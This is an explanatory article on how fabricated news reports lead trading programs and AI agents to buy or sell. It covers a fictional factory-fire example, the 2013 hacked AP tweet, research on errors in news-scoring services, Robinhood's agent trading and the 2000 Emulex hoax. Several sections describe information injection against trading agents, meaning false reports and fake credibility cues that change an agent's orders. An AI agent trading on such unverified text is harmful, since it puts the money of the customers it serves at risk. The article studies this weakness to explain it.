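# AI Agents That Profit from Fabricated Events Other Machines Read

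## How a false report becomes a trade

Computer programs place a large share of the orders in many financial markets. Some choose what to buy or sell by reading text such as news headlines, social media posts and company filings, often before anyone has checked it. Anyone who invents an event and gets a report of it to such a program may therefore cause a trade, and may be able to profit from it. AI systems also write text and place orders, so in principle an AI agent could invent the event or be the program that trades on the report.

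False reports moved prices long before today's AI existed. In 2000, a fake press release wiped $2.2 billion off the market value of Emulex, an American maker of network equipment, in 16 minutes (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*). In 2013, a false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account briefly caused the whole American stock market to fall. Since then, more machines have begun to act on their own on what they read, and more ordinary people own one.

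The path from an invented event to somebody's gain or loss has five links:

1. Someone makes a claim about the world.
2. A channel carries the claim: a social media site, a press-release service, a news wire.
3. A program reads it in its feed, the stream of headlines, posts, filings and prices that it takes in.
4. The program acts, usually by sending an order to buy or sell.
5. A price changes, or a payout does.

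Some contracts have no underlying share and pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, such as a company's earnings exceeding a certain figure. A false report can move the price of such a contract during trading. It can also mislead whoever decides whether the event happened, so that the contract pays the wrong side.

### One headline, from post to price

Halbrook Pumps is a fictional company whose shares last traded at $50. An anonymous user falsely posts that a fire has destroyed Halbrook's only factory. A data company that collects posts about listed firms includes the post in its feed. A hundred programs read the feed. Each manages an account with 80 Halbrook shares, and each sells all 80.

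The effect on the price depends on who is waiting to buy. An order is an instruction to a broker to buy or sell. *Understanding Order Types*, a bulletin for private investors from the SEC, the American securities regulator, describes the main kinds. A market order trades immediately at the best available price, while a limit order trades only at a stated price or better and waits if it can't. Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, which the SEC's *Market Maker* defines as firms that stand ready to buy and sell a particular stock continuously at a publicly quoted price. Liquidity is the amount that market makers and other traders will buy or sell close to the current price.

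Suppose that before the post, orders are waiting to buy 2,000 Halbrook shares at $50, another 2,000 at $49, and so on at each dollar down. The hundred programs send market orders to sell 8,000 shares in all. The first 2,000 sell at $50 and the last 2,000 at $47. The price has dropped 6%, though none of the buyers has yet changed their mind about Halbrook. This drop is the orders' price impact, which is how far a given amount of buying or selling moves the price.

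In practice, buyers do change their minds. A market maker who sees a hundred sell orders arrive in the same second has good reason to think that the sellers know something. If half of the waiting buy orders disappear, the rest cover only 1,000 shares at each dollar, and the same 8,000 shares now push the price down to $43, a fall of 14%. The price could fall further because some shareholders will have left stop orders, which turn into market orders once the price reaches a set level. A stop order at $45 would have added to the selling without its owner or any program reading about a fire.

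Ten minutes later Halbrook denies the story, the buyers come back, and the shares trade at $50 again. A sharp fall that largely reverses within minutes is a flash crash. Bouveret, Haferkorn and colleagues studied two such episodes in European government bonds in *Flash crashes on sovereign bond markets* (2022). They found that liquidity vanished before the crashes, so trades then moved prices sharply. On 29 May 2018 the yield on two-year Italian bonds, the annual return a buyer gets at the current price, moved by more than 1.8 percentage points within the day. Trading in Italian bond futures surged that day, but the market was very illiquid because the number of orders waiting to trade had collapsed.

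A sudden fall in prices can make traders pull back even when nobody has lied. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost about 9%, most of it within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss. Regulators traced the crash to a very large sale of index futures on an already nervous day. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, some trading firms told regulators they had wondered whether the prices on their screens were errors, and some had feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and others stopped bidding altogether. People and programs that never saw a false headline can therefore still react to the fall in price that follows it. In the Halbrook case, the market makers who pulled their orders were reacting to a false report in this indirect way.

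### Fixed rules and AI agents

The hundred programs could have been quite simple. A news-reading algorithm turns news or social media text into orders without a person deciding each one. The most basic kind follows a fixed rule, such as selling a company's shares if the account holds them and a headline contains both the company's name and a word from a list of disasters. Its designer can write down in advance every condition under which it will trade, but it will miss a report of the same fire that uses none of the listed words.

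An AI agent is a language model, a program trained on a great deal of text, that chooses and takes actions by itself. It acts by calling functions, known as tools, which can connect it to a brokerage account, for example. *Trading with your agent*, a help page from the American brokerage Robinhood, lists one tool that returns all of a customer's accounts and another that returns a snapshot of the portfolio. The agent can also place orders. An agent told to look after someone's savings has no written rule for factory fires, so after reading the Halbrook post it might check the share price, search for a second report, sell half the holding, or leave it alone.

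The trading agent that Wang and Saxena (2026) tested in *Fake News, Real Crashes* runs on about 130 lines of ordinary code around a single call to a model. Its instructions, written in English, tell it to follow price trends and hold one position at a time, and the model determines how those rules apply to the information it receives. Greg Ruppert, an executive at FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerages, therefore goes a little too far for agents that trade when he says in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that AI agents plan, decide and act "without predefined rules or logic programming". Because the model interprets the rules, an agent can make a check that no designer thought of, but a story that would match no keyword list can also influence its trades.

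Wang and Saxena write down what such an agent does each day as a function:

π(m, x) = (action, quantity, take-profit price, stop-loss price)

m is the market data (prices, volumes and indicators calculated from them), and x is text from news, social media and commentary. The action is to buy, sell or hold. The last two outputs are the prices at which the agent would later close the position, one to take a profit and one to limit a loss.

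Until recently, few people outside trading firms had anything like this. Robinhood opened its accounts to customers' own AI agents in May 2026. In September it announced agents built into its app, with a choice of OpenAI or Anthropic models. In *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, Roberts (2026) expected these built-in agents to reach millions of users. By September, according to Robinhood (2026), more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Customers can also subscribe to extra feeds for their agents. One, which costs $8 a month, tracks emerging stories in social media chatter about thousands of American stocks, connecting the second link of the chain to the third.

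Agent accounts are a small part of Robinhood's business. In July, when there were about 70,000 of them and Robinhood had 27.7 million customers, The Information reported that people were mostly experimenting and that some seemed to use their agents more for research than for trading. In late October, Robinhood's chief executive said agent accounts held over $250 million, according to the earnings-call transcript that 金融界 published as *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The same transcript gives total customer assets as nearly $400 billion, so agents held less than a tenth of one percent. Robinhood's own agents also ask the customer to approve each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. With approval on, a person can still stop a trade prompted by a false report, but may not check the trade carefully.

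Sums of this size would not move a giant company's share price much. But they could move the price of a small stock, which has few orders waiting, if many agents read the same post and react the same way.

### Who invents, who reads, who gains

Turning a false report into a trade can involve three separate parties: the fabricator, who makes up an event such as a fire; the readers, here the machines that act on it; and the beneficiary, who makes money from it. The fabricator may also be the beneficiary.

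The usual way to profit from a fall in a share price is short selling, which means selling borrowed shares and aiming to buy them back at a lower price. Someone who sold 1,000 borrowed Halbrook shares at $50 and bought them back at $44 would make $6,000, less fees and interest. If the price rose instead, the seller would lose money, and the potential loss is unlimited because a share price can keep rising. Short selling is legal, but using it to manipulate a price is illegal, according to the SEC's *An Introduction to Short Sales*.

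Other traders also gained. In the scenario where half the buyers left, the programs sold 8,000 shares at an average of $46.50. When the price returned to $50, whoever had bought those shares was $28,000 better off, and the accounts that sold them had given up the same amount. The buyers may just have had limit orders waiting. One might have been an AI agent with a standing instruction to buy after sharp falls. That agent would have profited from a fabricated event that other machines read, without inventing anything or seeing the post.

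People who fabricate reports may not trade on them. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported Syria's government, hijacked the Associated Press account in 2013 for political reasons. Others have fabricated reports as pranks. Investigators who trace the profits may therefore find a series of innocent people, and if they trace the post instead, its author may have no brokerage account.

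The loss tends to fall on whoever owns the machine that read the false report. In a risk notice on the product page *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood warns that agents may act on incomplete or outdated information and tells customers that they assume all risk for the orders their agents place.

Distinguishing the parties also helps in interpreting the experiments on AI agents. Wang and Saxena count an attack as a success whenever the false text changes the agent's decision, because they hold that any change already has value to an attacker. That seems too broad, since a changed decision may not earn anyone a profit. If only one of the hundred programs had read the Halbrook post, it would have sold 80 shares at $50, the price would not have moved, and a short seller would have made nothing. The attacker in their study can only post, and has no money or broker. They measure the fourth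 link, whether the machine acts. Whether anyone profits depends on the fifth link, which in turn depends on how many machines act together and how many buyers are waiting.

### What a program can tell from a sentence

Each of the hundred programs received a sentence, an account name and a time. A true report of a fire would have looked the same. In the function above, the agent receives market data and text, but no information about whether the text is true. An agent instructed to treat news as evidence and act on it therefore breaks none of its rules when it sells on a false report. False content that passes for ordinary evidence, known as information injection, is enough to cause the sale without the hidden commands used in prompt injection.

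Wang and Saxena conclude that no defence that looks only at the content can separate a fabricated report from a genuine one of the same shape. They argue that only provenance (the record of where an item came from and what was done to it) and the agent's own market situation can do so. Their argument applies to fakes that contain no checkable mistake. If Halbrook had three factories, for example, a program with access to the company's filings could notice that the post was wrong to say there was only one. The supply of fakes without such mistakes is limited mainly by how much the fabricator knows about the company.

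A publisher's name in a post is weak evidence of its source, because anyone can type it. Yet cues of this kind affected the agent in the experiments. The same false claim swayed it when the wording carried certain outward marks of credibility but not when those marks were removed, though it had verified nothing in either case. A digital signature is a stronger check because it can show that an item came from the publisher it names, but the publisher may still be mistaken, have been fooled, or have lost control of its account.

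A person reading the Halbrook post could not judge the sentence any better than a program can, but could telephone the factory. A program can do something similar by waiting for a second report. But Wang and Saxena put the useful life of a piece of trading news at seconds to minutes, and even a true report often has no second source in those first minutes. If the fire is real, the program that waits sells after the others have, at $43 or less.

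## The hacked Associated Press tweet of 2013

On the afternoon of Tuesday 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a large American news agency, and falsely reported that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. American share prices fell by about 1% and had recovered roughly six minutes after the post. News-reading machines may have caused the fall, as people often say, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the hack and the price movements.

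### From the post to the recovery

The post appeared at 1:07:50 pm Eastern time, as Gandel reported in the Fortune article *Tweet Retreat* (2013). Other users shared it about 4,000 times in less than a minute, according to *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014), a paper on how investors influence one another. Eric Hunsader, head of the market research firm Nanex, told Gandel that the first high-frequency trading firms reacted 15 seconds after the post. That is a long time for these firms, whose computers trade within tiny fractions of a second.

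The large fall seems to have come a little later. A trader's charts in *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)* show the selling starting about two minutes after the post. Over the next two or three minutes, futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, lost about 16 points. Some of the two-minute delay may come from counting from 1:07 instead of 1:07:50, which adds 50 seconds. A fall also has to reach a certain size before it shows on a chart.

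AP's communications department quickly used a separate Twitter account to call the tweet bogus, according to Business Insider's *Inside The Clever Hack That Fooled The AP*. Members of the President's staff and several AP reporters soon said it was false too. The finance blog post *I Survived the Flash Crash of ’13*, from The Reformed Broker, puts the length of the whole crash at three minutes. The trader's charts show a full recovery within six minutes of the tweet, which would be by about 1:14 pm.

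Many reporters work at the White House, so a real explosion would have produced more reports almost at once. The lack of them suggested the story was false even before anyone denied it. A program that waited for a second report would therefore have done well here, though in the Halbrook example it would have lost money if the fire had been real.

### What the figures measure

Published figures for the fall in the Dow Jones index differ slightly. Gandel gives 140 points, Rogow's Wall Street Journal article *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (2013) gives 145, *Manipulation and abuse on social media* (2015) gives 147, and WatersTechnology's *2013 Review* gives more than 150. The differences probably depend on which two moments each writer compared. The Dow is a scaled average of 30 share prices, so a point is not a sum of money. The index was near 14,700 that day, so each figure is a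 fall of about 1%. The 16-point fall in S&P 500 futures was also about 1%, because that index stood near 1,575.

*Manipulation and abuse on social media* describes the drop as one of the largest in the Dow's history, measured in points. That is hard to accept, because the index fell about 9% in the crash of May 2010.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Syrian Man Sentenced for Wide-Ranging Hacking Conspiracy* (2026) gives the most famous figure, a temporary loss of $136 billion in the value of the stocks that make up the Dow. The figure almost certainly describes the S&P 500 instead. If a 1% fall erased $136 billion, the companies were worth about $13.6 trillion in total. That is roughly what the S&P 500 companies were worth in April 2013, while the 30 companies in the Dow were worth about a third of it. WatersTechnology gives a similar loss of $121 billion for the S&P 500. A blog post on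 Scientific American's site, *Twitter twaddle and the psychology of crying screaming wolf*, puts the losses as high as $200 billion, which would require either a deeper fall or a wider group of companies.

These sums are temporary declines in market value, not permanent losses. Market value is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares in existence, the great majority of which nobody sold that afternoon. An investor who held shares from 1:07 to 1:15 lost nothing. The lasting losses fell on people who sold during the dip, and depend on how much they sold and at what price. For example, if traders sold $2 billion of shares at an average of 0.5% below the earlier price, they would have lost $10 million and the buyers would have gained it.

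Gandel thought it was hard to tell who had been hurt. Hunsader guessed that fast traders had gained a little from each of many slower ones, such as mutual funds, which work through large orders gradually and so are always in the market. He told Gandel that such brief crashes ruin nobody but cause many small losses. If he is right, most of the gains went to firms that had nothing to do with the hoax.

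### Who or what sold first

The usual version of the story comes from the Wall Street Journal. Rogow wrote on 6 May 2013 that a program had set off the selling because it found a certain combination of alarming words in a source it treated as legitimate. Rogow presented this as already known, but also wrote that regulators had not yet identified the firm or firms whose trades began the fall. The account is based on what programmers and traders thought likely, not on records of who traded.

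Those programmers and traders suspected a small firm. One senior programmer told Rogow that any computer science student in the country could have written such a program in less than a day. Alexei Miller, an executive at the custom software company DataArt, said that trying out a trading idea now cost $10,000, down from a million. The programmers and traders thought a small firm needed only enough orders to start a fall, because larger high-speed firms that follow price trends would then join in.

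Hunsader thought people had made the first trades. Most trading algorithms respond within milliseconds, and most of those that react to news wait for particular events, such as the monthly jobs figures. A 15-second delay looked to him more like a person reading a sentence and deciding to sell. Programs that follow the market then joined the selling. Some may also have already registered the bad news, which would have made them quicker to leave the market once prices began to move.

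The 15-second delay is some evidence that the fastest firms didn't trade directly on the post. But Rogow's sources had in mind a small firm with a simple program, which might check Twitter only every few seconds or receive posts through a slow feed. A 15-second delay fits such a program about as well as it fits a person, so Hunsader's observation and the Journal's theory could both be correct.

Another account puts less weight on the first sellers and more on the firms that stopped trading. The Master Tech Blog's *How many HFT firms actually use Twitter* (2013) reproduces a Bloomberg Businessweek article from the day after the hoax. The article reports a consensus that a handful of algorithms reacted to the tweet by selling a broad range of stocks, bonds and commodities. As prices started to fall, high-frequency firms withdrew from the market, as they had in May 2010, and liquidity dried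 up. The article warned that it would take months to learn exactly what had happened, and at least its claim about bonds looks wrong. Oil fell along with shares, but WatersTechnology reports that yields on American bonds fell, which means that bond prices rose and traders were, on balance, buying bonds.

The evidence that traders withdrew is stronger than the evidence for who the first sellers were. Hunsader, who disagreed about who sold first, said that 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds, faster than in the 2010 crash. The Reformed Broker also complained about how much trading depends on bots that switch off at the first sign of turbulence. If these accounts are right, whoever sold first may have caused only a small part of the 1% drop. Most of it would have come from programs that followed the price down and from buyers who left, as in the version of the Halbrook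 example where half of the buy orders vanish.

Human traders could also have joined the selling. According to Gandel, Bloomberg had recently begun to show tweets on the terminals that professional traders use, and a person can read one sentence and sell within 15 seconds. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* argues that one tweet alone could not explain the fall, and that AP's reputation and its account's verification badge led investors to act without checking, whatever their strategy. That explanation would apply equally to a person and to a program that listed AP as a trusted source.

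Exchange records that show which firm sent each order could settle who sold first. Without them, the safest reading is that one or more news-reading algorithms probably sold in response to the post, that people probably did too, and that automated trading made the fall larger and faster. The evidence does not show that a single algorithm caused the crash by trading on the tweet.

Some programs read the post and did not trade on it. Rogow describes firms that compared posts with dozens of other signals, including where the posts came from and whether other verified sources confirmed them. When nothing backed up the AP post, automatic switches stopped those firms' programs from trading. Whether a program that read tweets sold therefore depended largely on what other checks its designer had built in.

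### The hackers and what they wanted

The Syrian Electronic Army said it carried out the attack. Its members got into AP's account by tricking at least one employee into giving up login details, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Indictment USA v. Ahmad Umar Agha and Firas Dardar* (2018). The indictment lists the group's aims as spreading propaganda for President Bashar al-Assad and retaliating against his critics. It names Agha, who called himself The Pro, and Dardar, who called himself The Shadow, as members.

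The Shadow told The Desk in *A conversation with the Syrian Electronic Army* (2013) that America was an enemy the group had to damage, and that they had known the tweet would be "a big mess in the United States". A member of the group told VICE in *The Syrian Electronic Army Talk About Hacking the Guardian* that the attack had exposed how fragile the American economy was.

Neither remark quite shows that the hackers set out to move share prices. *Assad regime hacker who caused $136 billion market drop sentenced* (Markovic, 2026) quotes a more direct one, in which Agha told Business Insider that a steep fall in the Dow "was our goal of that hack attack". Less than a year before the hoax, according to Gandel, the futurist Jamais Cascio had publicly predicted that hackers could crash the market with a fake news story that Twitter bots then repeated. Still, hackers whose prank has just made headlines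 around the world have an obvious reason to claim they planned all of it. In 2014, *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* still called it an open question whether the tweet was meant to destabilise the market.

Wanting prices to fall also doesn't mean the hackers bet on it. The Shadow told Digital Trends that the group worked for its homeland and not for money. That statement is weak evidence about Dardar, because American prosecutors later accused him of extorting money from hacked businesses. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* describes the extortion case, which named Dardar and a third man, Peter Romar, but not Agha.

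The indictment accuses nobody of trading on the tweet and does not mention the fall in the market. Someone may still have done so. The prosecutors did not need to show a trade to bring their hacking charges, and anyone who knew about the post in advance could have sold shares short through an account with no visible link to the hackers. Finding out whether anyone did would require trading records.

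The hackers and the American government also disagree about who was in charge. The Shadow denied that the group received money or logistical help from the Syrian government. The member who spoke to VICE said Assad was proud of the group but that it was not doing the government's job. The Department of Justice now says members of Assad's inner circle, including the commander of Syria's General Intelligence Directorate, organised and led the conspiracy.

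### Charges and sentence

Prosecutors first charged Agha and Dardar on 12 June 2014, according to *Syrian hacker who served Assad regime gets 42 months in US prison* (Otto, 2026). An FBI affidavit from that year linked the takeover of AP's account to an email address Agha used, according to *Syrian Electronic Army hacker gets prison time for attacks on Western targets* (Matishak, 2026). In 2016 a court unsealed the charges, which included taking part in a hoax about a terrorist attack, and the FBI offered $100,000 for information leading to the two men's arrest.

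A grand jury indicted both men on 17 May 2018. Prosecutors sought the indictment then because a five-year time limit on some of the crimes was about to run out, according to The Washington Times (2018). The indictment has 11 counts: one of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and related offences, one of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and nine of aggravated identity theft. The first count includes the false report of an attack, but none of the counts is for market manipulation. The maximum prison terms for the two conspiracy counts were 5 and 20 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Members of Syrian Electronic Army Indicted for Conspiracy*.

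Agha remained a fugitive for years. American authorities took him into custody in 2025, and Matishak notes that the Department of Justice has not explained how. On 29 October 2026 a federal court in Virginia sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

The conspiracy ran from 24 August 2011 to 31 January 2014, according to the department's statement and the indictment. Markovic and Otto both put its end in January 2024, ten years too late. Otto also gives Agha's age as 42, but the department gave it as 22 in 2016, which would make him about 32 at sentencing.

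Agha's 42-month sentence covers more than the tweet. The department says he hacked about 47 media organisations, businesses, charities and government bodies, and it gives the tweet as one example. In another attack, he redirected about 3,500 visitors from the US Marine Corps' recruitment website to an image urging Marines to refuse their orders. Markovic reports from court filings that one company lost about $35,000 a day for around six months, and that an international charity lost $480,000. Unlike the $136 billion market drop, these much smaller losses did not reverse within minutes.

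Dardar is still a fugitive. Romar pleaded guilty in 2016 after Germany extradited him.

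## How trading programs read the news

If a program sold on the AP tweet, it was probably the simplest kind, which looks for words on a list. By 2013 trading firms could also buy news that another company's software had already scored. AI agents, which came later, read the text itself and write their own orders.

These programs can make different trades after reading the same sentence. One example is a true but routine headline about two fictional, publicly traded companies, "Corvane Steel wins Halbrook Pumps supplier award". Corvane has sold steel to Halbrook for years, and Halbrook has now given it a plaque.

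### Keyword rules

A keyword program sends an order when a headline or post matches both its list of company names and its list of words likely to move prices. According to Rogow, the kind of algorithm suspected in the AP case had probably existed for almost a decade by 2013.

Suppose a program buys $10,000 of a company's shares whenever a headline contains the company's name and the word "wins", because shares often rise when a company wins a contract. If a headline says that Corvane wins a plaque from Halbrook, the program buys shares in both companies. Corvane is a weak trade because the plaque earns it nothing, and Halbrook is a mistake because it gave the award. The designer could require the company's name to come before "wins", but the program would still miss a headline such as "Big government contract: Halbrook's rivals lose, Halbrook celebrates", which doesn't contain the word.

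Comparing a headline with a list takes a computer far less than a thousandth of a second. Nearly all the delay comes from getting the headline, so a program with a direct connection to a newswire will react sooner than one that checks a website every few seconds.

Some firms added cross-checks like those that kept their programs from trading on the AP post. Oli Freeling-Wilkinson, whose company Knowsis helped firms trade using social media, told Rogow that traders needed proper controls and couldn't treat Twitter like a news source.

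### News that arrives with scores

A machine-readable news service reads each article once and sells the results to many traders. *First to “Read” the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) describes how RavenPack, a major provider, does this. Its software takes in every article on the Dow Jones Newswire, a professional news service, and works out which companies the article mentions. It then tries to identify the type of event and each company's part in it, such as the buyer in a completed acquisition. It succeeded for only 35% of the relevant articles in the paper's sample.

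For each company, the software also produces scores from 0 to 100. A sentiment score above 50 means good news for the company, and a score below 50 means bad news. The relevance score measures how much the article concerns the company:

- A company gets 100 if the software recognises the type of event and the company plays an important part in it.
- It gets between 90 and 100 if its name is in the headline but the software can't identify the type of event.
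- It gets a low score if its part is minor. A bank that advised on somebody else's takeover typically gets about 20.

Some services also score novelty, so that a program can ignore a story that repeats an earlier one.

RavenPack advised its customers to use only articles with a relevance score of at least 90. That seems to have been good advice, because the researchers found that prices moved after articles above that level but not after those below it.

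The scores arrive about 300 milliseconds after the article. A subscriber's program then needs only a short rule, such as buying when relevance is at least 90 and sentiment is above 50. For the supplier award, the service might give Corvane a relevance of 95 and Halbrook 20, with mildly positive sentiment for both. The program would buy only Corvane, which is the right company, although a supplier award is a poor reason to buy a stock.

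None of these scores measures whether the article is true. An invented report of a factory fire would get the same relevance and sentiment scores as an accurate one, so subscribers depend on whatever checks the newswire made before publishing. When the service scores an article wrongly, all subscribers receive the same wrong score at the same moment.

### What happened when the scores were wrong

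It is hard to show that machine reading moves prices, because the news itself also moves them. After RavenPack launched its fast service in April 2009, the share of the two-minute price reaction to relevant articles that came in the first ten seconds rose from 28.4% to 35.7%. But other kinds of high-speed trading were growing in the same years and could explain the rise.

von Beschwitz and colleagues got around this problem by using RavenPack's own mistakes. The company released improved versions of its software in 2011 and 2012, and it gave the researchers the scores that each version produced for articles going back to 2004. The researchers treated the 2012 scores as the best measure of what an article was really about, and the older scores as what traders had received at the time. Where the two disagreed about whether an article was relevant, traders had probably received a wrong score.

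Some of these errors were false alarms, meaning articles that the old software scored at 90 or more and the new software scored lower or did not link to the company at all. The researchers compared price movements after false alarms before and after the launch. Nobody could have traded on the scores before April 2009, so the earlier movements show how prices responded to the articles alone. This comparison mattered because, even before the launch, false alarms moved prices more than articles that both versions scored as irrelevant.

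The sample contained 20,588 false alarms. Once the service was live, prices moved about half a basis point (0.005%) further in the direction of the sentiment score during the first five seconds. On a $50 share, the extra movement was about a quarter of a cent. Five seconds is too short for a person to read an article and trade on it, which suggests that programs caused the extra movement.

The price movement that followed false alarms began to reverse after about 30 seconds, when a fast human reader could have finished the article, and was mostly gone within two minutes. The paper compares this to a very small flash crash. The evidence is fairly good for the initial movement but weaker for the reversal. The estimated reversal was about as large as the initial movement but was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

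The old software also missed articles that the new software scored as relevant. The researchers used these to test whether a correct score makes prices react sooner. For each article they calculated the share of the price movement that came early:

early share = |r₁| / (|r₁| + |r₂|)

r₁ is the percentage change in price from one second before the article to five seconds after it, and r₂ is the change from then until two minutes after it. The vertical bars mean that only the size of each change counts. If a share rises by 0.1% at first and then by another 0.9%, its early share is 10%.

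The average early share was 13.2%. It was 1.3 percentage points higher when the old software had scored a relevant article correctly than when it had missed one. There was almost no such difference in the years before the launch, so the articles themselves probably don't explain it. Trading volume also shifted towards the first five seconds.

Liquidity fell more in those five seconds after correctly scored articles than after missed ones, probably because market makers offer less when they suspect faster traders already know something. The Halbrook market makers pulled their orders for the same reason.

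The test relies on 7,342 missed articles from after the launch, out of about 322,000, which is still a large sample. Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015) give a total of 24,963 errors in *First to 'read' the news*, a summary for general readers, but 17,621 of those articles date from before the launch, when nobody could have traded on the scores.

Two share buybacks illustrate the difference in speed. In May 2010 the biotechnology company Genzyme announced that it would buy back $2 billion of its shares. The old software recognised the announcement, and a large part of the price reaction came within five seconds. Four months earlier, Internet Capital Group had reported buying back 400,000 of its shares. The old software failed to link the report to the company, and the price did not respond for about 30 seconds. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Genzyme's buyback was hundreds of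 times larger and would have attracted attention anyway.

A false alarm from 23 May 2012 closely resembles the Halbrook headline. SPS Commerce, a software company, announced that NetSuite, another software company, had named it a partner of the year. The old software gave NetSuite a relevance of 96, and the new software gave it 20. NetSuite's share price rose immediately and fell part of the way back after 30 seconds. The researchers' chart of the movement covers only 25 cents, on a share worth about $45.

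The check that decides which company a story is about failed, even though the press release was accurate and nobody had lied. People can also misidentify the company. The paper itself describes the story as mainly about a company called Suite Cloud, but SuiteCloud is the name of NetSuite's own developer network.

The study shows that programs trade on a news service's scores even when the scores are wrong. It does not show that such errors are worth much money, since a quarter of a cent per share would rarely cover the cost of trading. The effects are probably larger elsewhere, because the study measured only one service, while other firms sold similar scores or read the news with their own software. Most of the articles were also routine, whereas a false report of a disaster would be a strong signal for every program to sell.

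Later versions of the paper found that the service affected prices most when the article was a press release. Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2018), in *First to "Read" the News*, attribute this to press releases being timelier and easier for software to interpret. In the published version (2020), they instead attribute it to the software being particularly good at discounting the positive spin in press releases. Under either explanation, the programs reacted most to articles that companies write about themselves. Software that discounts positive spin still can't verify that the company sent the release.

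### Language models that write the order

An AI agent replaces the word lists and the fixed buying rule with a language model's reading of the text. It may use a company's accounts and analysts' comments as well as prices and news. Other programs usually collect or summarise this material first. Wang and Saxena note that these programs typically don't filter it for accuracy and may pass on only a few headlines per company each day. The model may therefore receive a one-line summary without the details that would make a careful reader suspicious.

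The model can infer from the grammar of the supplier headline that Corvane received the award and Halbrook gave it. It can also factor in that a supplier award rarely changes anyone's profits. A sensible agent would probably hold, which means sending no order. But an agent instructed to follow price trends might buy Corvane if its shares were already rising and the news seemed to support the trend.

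A keyword program always responds to the same headline in the same way, but a program that uses a language model may not. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers. Wang and Saxena set it to zero to get one fixed decision for comparison, and slightly higher for their repeated tests.

AI agents are also slower. Many published designs divide the work among several roles, such as analyst, researcher, manager and trader, and call a model for each. According to Wang and Saxena, a decision made this way takes minutes, by which time any advantage from reading the news has faded, so they built their own agent around a single call. They also write that an agent "reasons in milliseconds", which is hard to reconcile with a delay of minutes. Even a single call to a large model usually takes a second or more.

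A program that uses scores could therefore have traded before an AI agent had finished reading. Trading late on a false report is costly. In the Halbrook example, the last programs to sell got the lowest price and so lost the most.

A slower program has more time to look for a second report before it sells, but published designs make little use of that time. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found none that described both checking where a report came from and comparing it with other sources.

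### AI agents at retail brokers

Robinhood's service for customers' own agents began on 27 May 2026 as a trial limited to shares. Robinhood (2026) planned to add options, cryptocurrency, futures and event contracts, which pay out depending on whether a specified event happens.

Robinhood customers can connect an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents use outside services. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the balances, holdings, transactions and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only in one account set aside for it. It can place orders without confirmation if the customer has told it to act without asking.

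The separate account is the most important limit on losses. Robinhood's chief executive pointed out on the October earnings call, transcribed by 金融界, that these accounts start empty. Customers therefore have to choose to move money into them. If there were still about 150,000 accounts by then, the $250 million in them averaged about $1,700 per account.

At first, agents could place only what Robinhood calls long equities orders, which meant they could buy shares and sell the ones they held but not sell short. An agent that buys shares with the account's own cash can lose everything in the account but no more. Some of the planned products could weaken this protection. Robinhood warns that certain complex options strategies can lose more than the amount invested.

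Robinhood's early list of tools for outside agents has ten entries. One simulates an order and returns any warnings before the agent places it, and another cancels an open order. None supplies or checks news. An agent with only these tools from Robinhood would have to get its news elsewhere, for example by searching the web.

Even so, Robinhood encourages customers to have their agents read the news. It suggests asking an agent to build a portfolio from news and industry reports, or to use news and social media sentiment to make the case for and against a share. It also suggests telling an agent to buy $100 worth of a share every time the price falls by 2% or more in a day. An agent following that instruction could profit from a false report without reading it, like the buyers in the Halbrook example.

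Robinhood says on its product page that it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit the outside agents, although customers can follow their activity in the app. It also advertises a coming feature that will let agents research and trade continuously or on a schedule. If trade approvals are on, an agent working overnight will often have to wait for its owner to wake up, so customers who want it to react to news immediately will have a reason to turn approvals off.

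The brokerage Robinhood also offers a credit card for agents and has customers set a spending limit for it during setup. Customers could similarly limit trading losses by keeping only a small balance in the agent's account.

Wang and Saxena report that Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed Robinhood in letting AI agents trade for customers. They also report that in June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chair 13 questions about trading agents at registered brokerages. The questions dealt with herding and correlated decisions, in which many customers' agents make the same trade at the same time.

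## Hoaxes made for profit

No public record shows that anyone who knew about the false Associated Press tweet in advance traded on it. Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old college student in California, traded on his own hoax in August 2000, and court records give his profit and punishment in unusual detail. In most later cases, either the author of the false report is unknown or nobody has shown that the author traded.

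### Emulex, August 2000

Jakob first made an ordinary bet that Emulex's share price would fall. He sold short 3,000 shares on 17 and 18 August at an average of $80, according to the SEC's civil complaint against him (SEC, 2000). By 24 August the price had passed $113, and he would have lost more than $97,000 by buying the shares back.

That evening he pretended to represent Emulex and emailed a press release to Internet Wire, a press release distributor where he had worked until recently. The release falsely stated that the SEC was investigating Emulex's accounts, that its chief executive had resigned, and that the company would restate its earnings from a profit to a loss. Internet Wire sent it out at 9:30 the next morning.

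Most of the damage came 43 minutes later, at 10:13, when a news service published a headline taken from the release. Over the next 16 minutes, investors traded 2.3 million shares and the price fell from $103.94 to $43, which cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion. Emulex told Nasdaq that the release was false, and the exchange halted trading at 10:29. Trading resumed later that day, and the price recovered to $105.75 by the close.

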